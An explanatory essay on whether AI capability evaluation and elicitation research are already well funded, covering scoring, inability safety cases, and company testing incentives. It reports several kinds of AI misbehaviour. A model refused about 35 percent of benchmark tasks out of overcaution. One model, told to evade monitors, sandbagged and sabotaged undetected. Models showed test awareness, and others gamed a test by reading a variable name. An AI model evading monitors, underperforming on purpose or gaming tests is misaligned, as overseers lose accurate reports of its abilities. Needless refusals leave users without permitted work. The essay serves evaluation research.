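# Do Companies and Governments Already Supply Enough AI Evaluation Work?

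## What AI evaluations measure and what elicitation adds

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model tasks under set conditions, then scores and reports the results. AI companies run evaluations to improve and sell their products. Governments and safety researchers run them to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Some people who set priorities in AI safety think this work no longer needs extra researchers or charitable money, because companies, governments and specialist testing firms already pay for it. Others reply that these buyers pay for plenty of tests but very little research on how to test well. The disagreement is partly about money and headcount, and partly about the technical question of whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested.

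Most of the argument concerns capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do (such as whether it lies or refuses a harmful request). The term covers the whole process, from tasks and test conditions to scoring and reporting.

### One task, from prompt to score

One kind of AI evaluation is the capture-the-flag challenge, a standard exercise in computer security. The evaluator sets up a small computer system with a flaw and hides a random string of characters, the flag, where only someone who exploits the flaw can reach it. The prompt describes the target in plain English and tells the model to find the flag. The model writes a command, perhaps one that lists the programs running on the target. Software runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing its next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or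 uses up its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and write during one attempt. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A few lines of code then compare the answer with the flag and record 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, recommend the format partly because scoring is fast and automatic, and nobody has to judge a near miss.

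Models behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task and average the results across many tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave each model five attempts at each of the 71 challenges in a set from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Scoring methods vary by subject. For programming tasks, evaluators usually run the finished code against a set of tests. For medical advice, a second AI model may grade the answer against criteria written by doctors.

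Suppose the model scores 40 percent. The evaluator chose the wording of the prompt, the commands available to the model, the budget and the number of attempts, and changing any of these could have changed the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, says a capability claim that omits these choices is really a claim about a test configuration.

### Four kinds of work

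People speak of "evals" as one activity, but it takes in at least four jobs.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and someone has to build it. For *Terminal-Bench*, Merrill et al. (2026) assembled 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Each has its own computer environment, a solution written by a human and tests to check the result. Small mistakes in a task can make scores misleading. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in only one place, a competent model can fail because it saved the script elsewhere. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is more likely broken than the model incapable.

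Running the benchmark is mostly engineering. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluator METR updates as it tests new models, describes six independent runs on each task, about a thousand in all. The runs could in theory take a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers must check runs in which the model may have gotten its score without doing the work.

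Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability. METR (2024) published guidelines for this, in which the evaluator first runs the model on a small practice set of tasks and sorts the failures. Some are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds that a little more training would remove, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. The evaluator fixes these and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. Other failures look real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator makes an honest attempt to fix these on the practice set and accepts any that remain in the final test. Some habits fall in between because they help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. The scheme is sensible, but METR itself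 called it informed guesswork and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as described.

The fourth job is evaluation methodology, or research on how to measure well. It covers the statistics of small samples, which elicitation techniques work, and construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. McFadyen and colleagues did this kind of research when they varied the test conditions on seven existing benchmarks, changing the size of the budget, how often a model could resubmit, and whether it was told that an answer was wrong. Their main result is more about testing in general than about any one model. A buyer can pay for many benchmarks and test runs without paying for any research of this kind, and much of the dispute over whether evaluation needs more people is about how often that happens.

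### How evaluators draw out ability

Prompting takes the least effort. The evaluator rewords the instructions, for instance to make the model plan first or split the task into parts. The next step is to give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or web access, and a scaffold, which is the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results so that it can act in steps. The loop in the capture-the-flag example, which evaluators call ReAct, is about the simplest scaffold. METR also uses a more elaborate one called Triframe, in which one copy of the model writes advice on strategy, several generate possible actions, and others rate those actions. Only the highest-rated action is carried out.

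More elaborate software does not reliably produce better results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these general scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. METR found no statistically significant advantage for the specialised products on the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. People usually work with those products interactively, whereas METR's tasks involve no user, which may partly explain the result. Still, a simple scaffold does not by itself show that an evaluation is weak.

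A larger token budget lets the model work for longer, find its own mistakes and try another route. A model can hold only so much text at once, so on very long runs the scaffold replaces the early part of the record with a summary. Evaluators can also use the same tokens for repeated attempts, either by starting afresh or by resubmitting within one run. Repeated attempts help most when there is a way to check which answers are right, such as the flag in a capture-the-flag task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that models gained much more from resubmitting when they learned whether each answer was correct.

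Fine-tuning goes furthest because it changes the model. The evaluator trains the model further on examples of the task, which can remove refusals and bad habits as well as teach a skill. But *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that training on human demonstrations teaches human strategies, which may not be the model's best ones. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

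An evaluation may miss some of a model's abilities, whatever mix of methods it uses. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation records and what the model would show under stronger elicitation.

### Worst-case, typical and best performance

Because results vary between attempts, a model's performance can be measured in several ways. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its typical performance is p. The chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators write as pass@k, and the chance that it succeeds every time is p^k, or pass^k. Anthropic gives the example of a model that succeeds 75 percent of the time, which has only about a 42 percent chance of succeeding on all of three attempts. Its chance of succeeding on at least one of them is about 98 percent.

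A customer who wants software to handle refunds cares about its typical performance and, if nobody is watching, its worst performance, because each failure affects someone. A safety decision about misuse depends on the capability ceiling, the best performance that a model can be brought to. For example, a model that breaks into a certain kind of system on 5 percent of attempts is close to useless as a product, but an attacker who can try a hundred times and see when an attempt has worked will get in with a probability above 99 percent. The term "worst case" can cause confusion here, because the public is in most danger when the model performs at its best. Where safety depends on a safeguard, such as a model's refusal to help with weapons, the evaluator wants to know how the safeguard performs at its worst.

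The arithmetic works for a single task but not for a success rate averaged over many tasks. METR looked at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and GPT-5 succeeded on these about half the time. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. More attempts with the same setup help with the inconsistent group. The tasks it never solved would need a different setup, and even that might not work.

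An evaluator may also have good reason to test a model below its full capability. To track how fast models improve at short cybersecurity tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. This setup understates what the models can do, as AISI acknowledges, but it keeps scores below the top of the scale and makes them comparable across models. Such a score misleads readers who take it for the model's maximum. AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers the rule of thumb that a reported score is only a lower bound if the plot of score against budget is still rising where the test stopped.

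### The inability argument

Safety decisions often rest on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk from a system is acceptable. The simplest kind, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, holds that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Reduced to its steps, this inability argument runs:

1. Causing the harm requires ability X.
2. The model failed at X under strong elicitation.
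3. So the model cannot cause the harm.

Goemans and colleagues give the example of someone without technical skill attacking critical infrastructure. The relevant capability is an AI model's ability to raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws. They use capture-the-flag tasks as a proxy for this ability and set the score that would count as dangerous based on how real people perform on the same tasks.

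The argument depends mainly on its second step, that no realistic attempt would have succeeded, and the evaluator's only evidence for this is a record of failed attempts. Security experts can debate the first step without using the model, and the third is only the conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, stress that one success proves the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator did not find the right prompt, scaffold or training data.

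AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, but some did with more. An evaluator who had applied the 2.5-million-token cap would have recorded only failures, and could have used them to argue that the models were unable to complete the attack.

Running the same test more often does not fix this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats the claim of absence as a statistical test against a chosen success rate. Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a success rate of one in a hundred. At that rate, n independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.99^n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. That is more attempts than most evaluators make at a task, and 299 failures would bound the success rate only for the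 setup that produced them. Repetition also cannot rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it is being tested.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on a model's abilities under current methods. This seems literally true, but a safety case about misuse does not need an absolute limit. Its evaluators need to draw out more of the model's abilities than the people they are worried about could. Goemans and colleagues accordingly ask for light elicitation where the threat is an amateur and the most thorough available where it is a state. Redwood Research gives the example of using a hundred full-time contractors to stand in for lone terrorists, who are fewer and probably less skilled. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, though they doubt that evaluators did it well enough when they wrote. The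 approach becomes much harder once a developer releases the model's weights, since anyone can then apply techniques that did not exist at the time of the test. It also does not address the risk that a model might, of its own accord, use abilities that no human had found.

So the second step is defensible if narrowed to the claim that the evaluator tried harder than the relevant adversary will. That claim requires evidence of effort as well as a score. Goemans and colleagues want a record of the elicitation and transcripts of the runs, open to independent review. METR suggests a more demanding check, in which a second team tries to beat the first team's result.

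The argument also no longer holds once models start to pass the tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the company's own report, quoted in the LessWrong post *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, the model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so these could no longer help to rule the ability out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. In the final count, none of them thought that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the post, five had first answered "probably" or "yes", and Anthropic re-interviewed only those five.

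## What it means for a field to be neglected or saturated

People deciding where to give money or spend a career often first ask how many others already work on a problem. If few do, the problem is neglected, and a newcomer can probably find something useful and fairly easy to do. A field with many people may be saturated, meaning that one more researcher or dollar adds little. (A saturated benchmark, by contrast, is a test on which models score near the maximum.) People who claim that AI evaluation needs no more help borrow this reasoning from effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar or hour.

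### The formula and the logarithm behind it

The movement's standard tool rates a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, helped to make it quantitative. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each factor as a ratio, under slightly different names:

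- Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar or person.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar or person. Neglectedness is proportional to 1/R, where R is the resources the problem already receives. An extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase for a field that has $10 million, but only a 0.1 percent increase for one that has $1 billion.

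This much is true of any field by definition, but it can guide funding decisions once we assume that the same percentage increase in funding buys about the same progress in a crowded field as in an empty one. Returns are then logarithmic, and the total value of the work is V(R) = a + c·ln R, where R is the field's funding and a and c are constants. The next dollar adds about c/R, the slope of that curve, so an extra dollar adds a tenth as much in a field with ten times the money. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* calls logarithmic returns the most plausible, but allows that returns might diminish faster or slightly slower.

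In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt explained why the benefits of research might grow with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. He treats a field as a collection of separate problems, some a thousand times as hard as others, where the hard ones are worth no more on average than the easy ones. Researchers solve the easy ones first. If each tenfold step in difficulty contains about the same number of problems, then solving the problems in each step takes about ten times the resources of the previous step and yields about the same benefit. As an example, he notes that the number of newly approved drugs in the US has risen roughly in a straight line while the resources going into drug development grew exponentially.

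Returns fit a logarithmic curve only loosely. If they were exactly logarithmic, doubling a field's total resources would halve the value of the next unit. In a spreadsheet model where people worked on 100 problems in parallel, Cotton-Barratt found that doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut that value by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He also expects returns to be better than logarithmic near the start of a field and worse near the end.

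Cotton-Barratt reached almost the same formula by another route, for a single problem of unknown difficulty. The value of an extra dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is total spending to date and k is tractability. In his simplest case, k = p/ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. If a funder thinks there is an even chance of success by the time spending reaches a hundred times today's total, k is about 0.11. If the funder thinks it would take a thousand times today's total, k is about 0.07. Raising the estimated spending tenfold therefore lowers k by only a third, which is one reason to concentrate on importance and neglectedness. The exception is a problem that probably has no solution, such as building a perpetual-motion machine, because p is then close to zero and the work isn't worth funding however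 neglected it is.

### How a boundary can be worth a factor of 40

The value of R in the formula depends on how the field is defined. To use invented figures, suppose that AI evaluation as a whole receives $200 million a year, of which $5 million goes to evaluation methodology. A donor who classifies a methodology grant as "evaluation" will value it in proportion to 1/200, but classifying it as "evaluation methodology" changes the proportion to 1/5 and makes each dollar look 40 times as valuable.

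Redrawing the field's boundary this way raises its neglectedness score from about 5.4 to about 8.6 on 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of 3 points or less between two problems as a close call and has reasonable confidence in a difference of 4 or more. The shift of about 3.2 points is therefore almost enough to decide the comparison before anyone has looked at the work.

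80,000 Hours warns that narrowly drawn problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. It recommends using the same boundary for importance as for neglectedness. The factor of 40 holds only if methodology accounts for all the value of evaluation, because the calculation reduced R without changing c. If methodology accounts for a share s of that value and is equally tractable, the factor is 40s.

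The donor should also count what 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. Engineers who improve a scaffold to sell a coding product learn something about elicitation, even though nobody calls it methodology research. If such work were worth as much as another $20 million of direct research, the effective R would be $25 million.

| Assumption (invented figures) | Value of a methodology dollar relative to an average evaluation dollar |
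|---|---|
| Methodology carries all the value of evaluation | 40 |
| It carries a quarter of the value | 10 |
| It carries a quarter, and companies' product work adds the equivalent of $20 million | 2 |
| It carries 2.5 percent, with no help from product work | 1 |

The figures in the table also depend on the shape of the returns curve. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who used the number of first-rate contributors as a rough measure of progress and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. If returns to evaluation work followed a square root, the top figure would be about 6 instead of 40.

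The narrow boundary may still be justified. If there is no indirect effort, methodology needs to account for only 2.5 percent of the value of evaluation to break even, which is a low bar. An argument that a model is unable to do something needs evidence of effort, which test scores alone do not provide. Methodology is of little use without tests, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. But when two things are useful only together, it is usually better to fund the scarcer one.

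Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argue for defining fields narrowly in general. They recommend asking how much money goes to a particular solution, since a well-funded problem can have solutions that get very little funding. For example, funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people after one.

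Replies to the post show how this can go wrong. The post had also named rainforest preservation as a neglected answer to climate change, and a commenter pointed out that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, described a firm that makes biosensors with an unusual kind of molecule. Almost no other firm makes that kind of sensor, but the firm still faces a lot of competition from other laboratory tests, because customers only want a test that works.

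So the boundary around methodology is legitimate if the buyers spending the $195 million outside it do not already answer the same questions as a by-product. The right boundary also depends on who is planning. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Linsefors and Amber Dawn that a cause is just a cluster of solutions that is convenient to plan around because they draw on the same knowledge and contacts. A grantmaker with a budget for this year can plan around something as narrow as elicitation research, but a student choosing a field for the next twenty years probably cannot, because the best solutions will change. 1/R also stops being a useful guide when the field is defined too narrowly. For example, research on how to elicit one skill from one model may have no funding at all, which would make 1/R infinite.

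### When neglect is a bad sign

A field may have little money because it offers few good opportunities. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers an extreme case in which all other donors share one donor's values and knowledge. They would move money to causes where the next dollar did more good, until it did equal good in every cause they funded. Neglectedness would then not predict how much good the next dollar would do among the funded causes. The next dollar would do the least good in the unfunded causes, even though they would be the most neglected.

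Real donors are less informed than that and disagree more, so the post's model covers the cases in between. In the model, the value of the next dollar is (v + u)/r, where v is the importance and tractability that a donor can see, u is whatever the donor has missed, and r is other people's spending. A small r raises the fraction directly, but if other people can see part of u, a small r is also some evidence that u is low. In most cases, neglect still raises the expected value of the next dollar, but by less than 1/R implies.

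The post recommends looking for causes that others ignore for reasons unrelated to how much good those causes do. 80,000 Hours similarly says that neglectedness is a good proxy only when the reasons for the neglect are bad. AI companies know more about testing models than almost anyone, so if they spend little on evaluation methodology, they may have made an informed judgement that it is not worth funding. But they would be judging its value for their own purposes, which include selling the model. Low spending by a government institute whose job is to assess dangerous capabilities would weaken the case for methodology more, because the institute has roughly the same goals as a safety-minded donor.

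The assumption of diminishing returns is also questionable. A business that could cut its costs by growing would grow and take customers from its rivals, so competition pushes firms to the point where further growth stops helping. The post doubts that donors put the same pressure on charities. 80,000 Hours still expects diminishing returns in broad areas, but accepts that returns can increase when fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue. The imaginary methodology field probably falls below that line, since 80,000 Hours' scale pairs $10 million with about a hundred full-time staff. Increasing returns are plausible there because some work, such as METR's proposed check on elicitation, needs a second team to compete with the first.

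When people can estimate directly what a grant would achieve, they should do that instead of using the framework. 80,000 Hours keeps the three factors for cases such as original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Developing evaluation methods is such a case, but running an existing benchmark on a new model is not.

### The saturation argument

The argument that evaluation has enough support has four premises:

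1. Companies and governments want to know what AI models can do.
2. Money and staff follow that demand.
3. What the buyers pay for is what inability arguments need.
4. Where buyers already pay for the needed work, an extra researcher or grant mostly duplicates it or displaces it.

If all four are true, evaluation is saturated, however important it is. Its importance even supports the argument, because people will pay more for a test when more depends on it. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to vaccinating children, which it calls extremely effective but unlikely to be a top opportunity for new donors, because governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously. The argument is most vulnerable where evaluation differs from vaccination. A vaccine protects a child equally well whoever pays for it, but a test that a company runs to improve its product may not help show that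 the product is safe.

There is decent evidence that people have moved into evaluation work in response to demand. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June, argue that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and they put capability evaluations first in their list of what much of the AI safety community does instead. Job advertisements in the field have also shifted towards people who can build test suites and attack models before release. This evidence gives only limited support to the view that the field is saturated. Nguyen and Barnett say that the division of labour is not necessarily a mistake, and a field can be larger than neighbouring fields and still too small for its task. Vacancies are also ambiguous, because they show that employers have found the money, but those that stay open suggest that researchers are scarce.

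People's reasons for entering the field are also somewhat uncertain. *Have we already lost*, another LessWrong post, looks back at the AI safety community's plans in 2024, which included steering talent into evaluations. The aim was partly to build political will and partly to provide the tests companies needed to carry out conditional safety commitments. According to the post, the community put a great deal of effort into this. So some of the growth came from people who deliberately chose the field to reduce risk. If they now left because the field looked full, it might no longer be full.

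*The Evals Gap*, published in November 2024 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, is an early and thorough statement of the opposing view. Apollo argued that high-stakes decisions could require more and better evaluations than were available. Companies had tied decisions about releasing models to the results of tests, some of which did not yet exist. Apollo also reported a consensus among the developers, government institutes and other evaluators it dealt with that existing tests could only spot-check an area of risk, though it based this on conversations, not a structured survey.

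Apollo asked funders to pay for building tests and for the science of evaluation, as well as for running tests. Running them is often perhaps 10 percent of the total effort, and a small research team can need months of full-time work to develop one good suite. Apollo also described elicitation as unsolved, because evaluators had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried to draw out a model's abilities. It compared the problem to finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests. Developers search extensively for jailbreaks before a release, but users still tend to find new ones within hours or days.

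Apollo stood to gain from the spending it recommended, and companies and governments have had two years to respond. Its complaint that voluntary commitments gave companies little reason to pay for tests is the most likely to be out of date. More money alone would not resolve its complaint about method, since buyers can spend it all on more tests. Apollo also expected the need for testing to grow, because more capable models can do more things, and each takes longer to test. If so, the need could outgrow the field even if the field doubled in size.

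The premise about duplication and displacement needs care even if buyers are paying for the right work. Duplication means the same work happens twice, while displacement means someone else stops paying because the newcomer has started. When considering an outside donor, Cotton-Barratt first assumes that neither early success nor new money changes what other funders do. He admits this assumption can fail, since good early work may attract funding and a later glut may drive it away.

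When a donor displaces other funding, that money still goes to something else, and Cotton-Barratt values it at a fraction V of what the donor would have done with it. He suggests 0.8 for a malaria vaccine, because other funders would probably find a project that is nearly as useful. If a grant paid for tests that an AI company would otherwise have bought, the company would keep the money for its own purposes, and a donor worried about AI risk might well set V near zero. Displacement, if it happens, is therefore a more serious objection in this field than in global health.

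### Ten companies, one public body and an empty field

A field's total budget can tell a donor little about whether more work is needed. Suppose ten AI companies each spend $10 million a year learning how to elicit the same abilities, and none of them publishes. The field has $100 million and looks crowded, but the companies have all learned roughly the same lessons, and governments, academics and the public have learned nothing. An outside researcher who redid the work in the open would give the public something new, but that may still be a poor use of a grant. If a funder or regulator could persuade one company to publish, everyone would have the result for a fraction of the money, so the neglected task is disclosure. The repetition does have some value. If ten teams try different things and all fail to elicit an ability, that is better evidence of its absence than one team's failure, but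 only someone with access to all ten records can use that evidence.

Now suppose that a single public body spends $10 million on this work and publishes every method, task and transcript. By the formula, this field is ten times as neglected as the companies' field. But a researcher who repeated the body's work would add little beyond a check on it, because anyone can already download the results. For a donor who cares about what the public knows, the formula ranks the two fields in the wrong order. Spending is a reasonable measure of crowding only when each dollar produces a similar amount of shared knowledge in both fields. The formula also leaves out the fact that published work makes further research easier, so a newcomer with a new question may achieve more in this field than in an empty one.

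The hardest case is work that nobody does because it looks unpromising. From outside, it looks the same as an overlooked opportunity, because both have a small R. Knowing that people tried and failed does not settle which it is. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality, and observes that a failure can mean either a bad approach or a hard problem. If the approach is bad, the right response is to try another, but if the problem itself is hard, the choice is between persisting and giving up.

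Neglected problems in evaluation methodology vary in how tractable they are. If Barnett and Thiergart are right about upper limits, a funder who wants a guaranteed capability ceiling that holds against every future technique may be paying for something impossible, and the lack of competition for such grants is not a reason to make them. Estimating how much a score would rise if someone spent ten times as much on elicitation is a more modest project. It might also fail, but a funder could test the estimates by spending that much on a few models and comparing the results.

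## What AI companies test for their own purposes

A company that sells access to an AI model loses money whenever the model could have done what a customer wanted but failed to. Companies therefore have a reason to close the elicitation gap even if none of their staff worry about catastrophe. If this motive is strong enough, the saturation argument is right that safety researchers and charities can leave elicitation to the market.

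### Why products depend on elicitation

Companies compete on published scores, and better elicitation raises those scores. OpenAI advertised in its November 2026 launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. An engineer who found a scaffold that added two points would have given OpenAI a larger lead to advertise.

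Companies can also spend more on elicitation than almost anyone else. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days writing, testing and reviewing code until they had one that worked. Unlike customers, company staff can retrain a model to remove its refusals or test versions that are not yet on sale. These advantages in compute and access probably matter more than the companies' software, since METR found no significant benefit from their own coding products over general scaffolds.

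The argument also depends on general methods carrying over from useful tasks to dangerous ones, and in cybersecurity they clearly do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a company report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an attack on a widely used web browser. OpenAI ran the model in Codex, its ordinary coding product, at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (extra agents that take on parts of the work). Experts supervised the run but gave the model no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack built on previously unknown flaws. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's work on a product for programmers thus also produced evidence that the model could be dangerous.

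Security teams want to find flaws for much the same reason attackers do, and they pay for help finding them. OpenAI sells them GPT-6 Cyber, a special version of its model. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Firefox's maker rated high severity.

### Biology, AI research and sabotage

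Drug companies pay for many AI skills closely related to those needed to make a biological weapon, though no customer pays for help with the weapon itself. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the customers for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology. To make version 5.5 of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI fine-tuned its general model GPT-5.5, in effect at its customers' expense, and worked with industry experts on tests of medicinal chemistry and laboratory protocols.

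OpenAI's safety framework has two danger levels for biology, High and Critical. The threat model is a novice trying to make a known pathogen for High and an expert trying to make a new one for Critical. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reached High but not Critical. Because OpenAI had trained the model in biology, its failure to reach Critical is better evidence of inability than the same failure by the general model would be.

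General improvements to a model also seem to carry over to biology. GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October 2026, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training in biology, but it beat version 5.5 on all three life-science tests that OpenAI used. Its score in medicinal chemistry, for example, rose from 28.9 to 49.6 percent. A company that improves its model for programmers and lawyers is therefore probably also improving it for anyone who would misuse biology.

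A model's ability can carry over from one use to another even when the effort to measure it does not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that the company's latest models matched or beat specialised biology software on most protein tasks. Two months earlier, in one of its safety tests for Astra, OpenAI gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Only one would, but the model was not told this. Astra scored 0 percent, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. Someone who knew that there was one right answer and guessed would score 20 percent.

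The two results come from different tasks and partly from different models, so they do not contradict each other. But Astra's zero may mean the task was broken, a possibility that Anthropic's guide to evaluations warns about. The protein-design researchers had a reason to keep working until the model succeeded, while a safety team can take a zero as good news and stop. But OpenAI did read the transcripts, and it retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from a variable's name.

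AI research is an unusual case because the company is its own customer. It wants its research to go faster, so it has a strong reason to draw out its models' ability to do this work. OpenAI tests models on 41 real bugs that came from its internal experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 percent of them in September, which was still below OpenAI's threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement.

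Companies have the weakest commercial incentive to test for sabotage. Users complain when a coding agent fails, which gives the company a transcript to study and a reason to fix the problem, but they don't complain that a model is bad at sabotage. Companies still test for it because they run these agents on their own systems. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

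Most elicitation methods also assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model could perform well for customers but deliberately fail sabotage tests, and better scaffolds would not reveal its ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. Some of its biology scores fell slightly, and he wonders whether it underperformed deliberately, but he treats this as a general worry, not a finding.

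### When a high score costs money

A test result showing that a model is dangerous can lead to a worse product. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. The model flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had made Fable 5's safeguards stricter than ideal and that they would frustrate some users.

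A company's own testing can also keep a model off the market. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because its abilities had increased so much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Near a danger threshold, then, another week of elicitation could cost a company a great deal of revenue. Even honest evaluators can lean slightly towards the convenient answer when they decide how many attempts to allow, which failures to blame on bugs and when to stop. Such choices often have innocent explanations. For one test of AI research skill, OpenAI cut the time limit from the benchmark's usual ten hours to five. The obvious motive is to save compute, but the shorter limit still makes a low score less informative.

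Companies can also change the tests. Anthropic observed in a 2024 call for proposals, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, that when models did very well on a danger test, experts usually concluded that the test was too easy to justify alarm. The experts may well have been right each time. But if a company re-examines only the tests that models score highly on, it will remove false alarms and keep tests that wrongly suggest a model is safe. OpenAI has recently done better, retiring the protein-binding test and another biology test even though Astra had scored far below the danger mark on both.

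There is also good evidence that companies report unwelcome results. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Anthropic treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

A high rating does not necessarily stop sales either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put models with comparable hacking abilities on open sale two weeks after limiting its best cybersecurity model to approved teams. If a company can admit that a model is dangerous and still sell it with safeguards, it has less reason to hide the danger and no longer needs an inability argument for it. Companies still need inability arguments for thresholds they have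 not admitted reaching, such as OpenAI's Critical level in biology, and they are most tempted to stop testing early there.

### What the 2025 reports failed to show

A 2025 review of safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that the published results mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The companies often left out their reasoning. OpenAI, for example, gave results from four biology tests of its o3 model, which was close to saturating one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still placed o3 just below its High threshold and did not explain what score would have changed that decision.

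Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of biological and similar weapons, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but mostly did not explain what the thresholds on individual tests meant or which tests led to that judgment.

The cybersecurity sections had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models did too poorly on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system solved 70 percent of them without using the internet. Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, and Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of them. Google DeepMind's scores were at least low enough to suggest its model was safe, though it did not publish the thresholds.

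The review also gave examples of poor elicitation:

- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier gotten 0.51 from the same model.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
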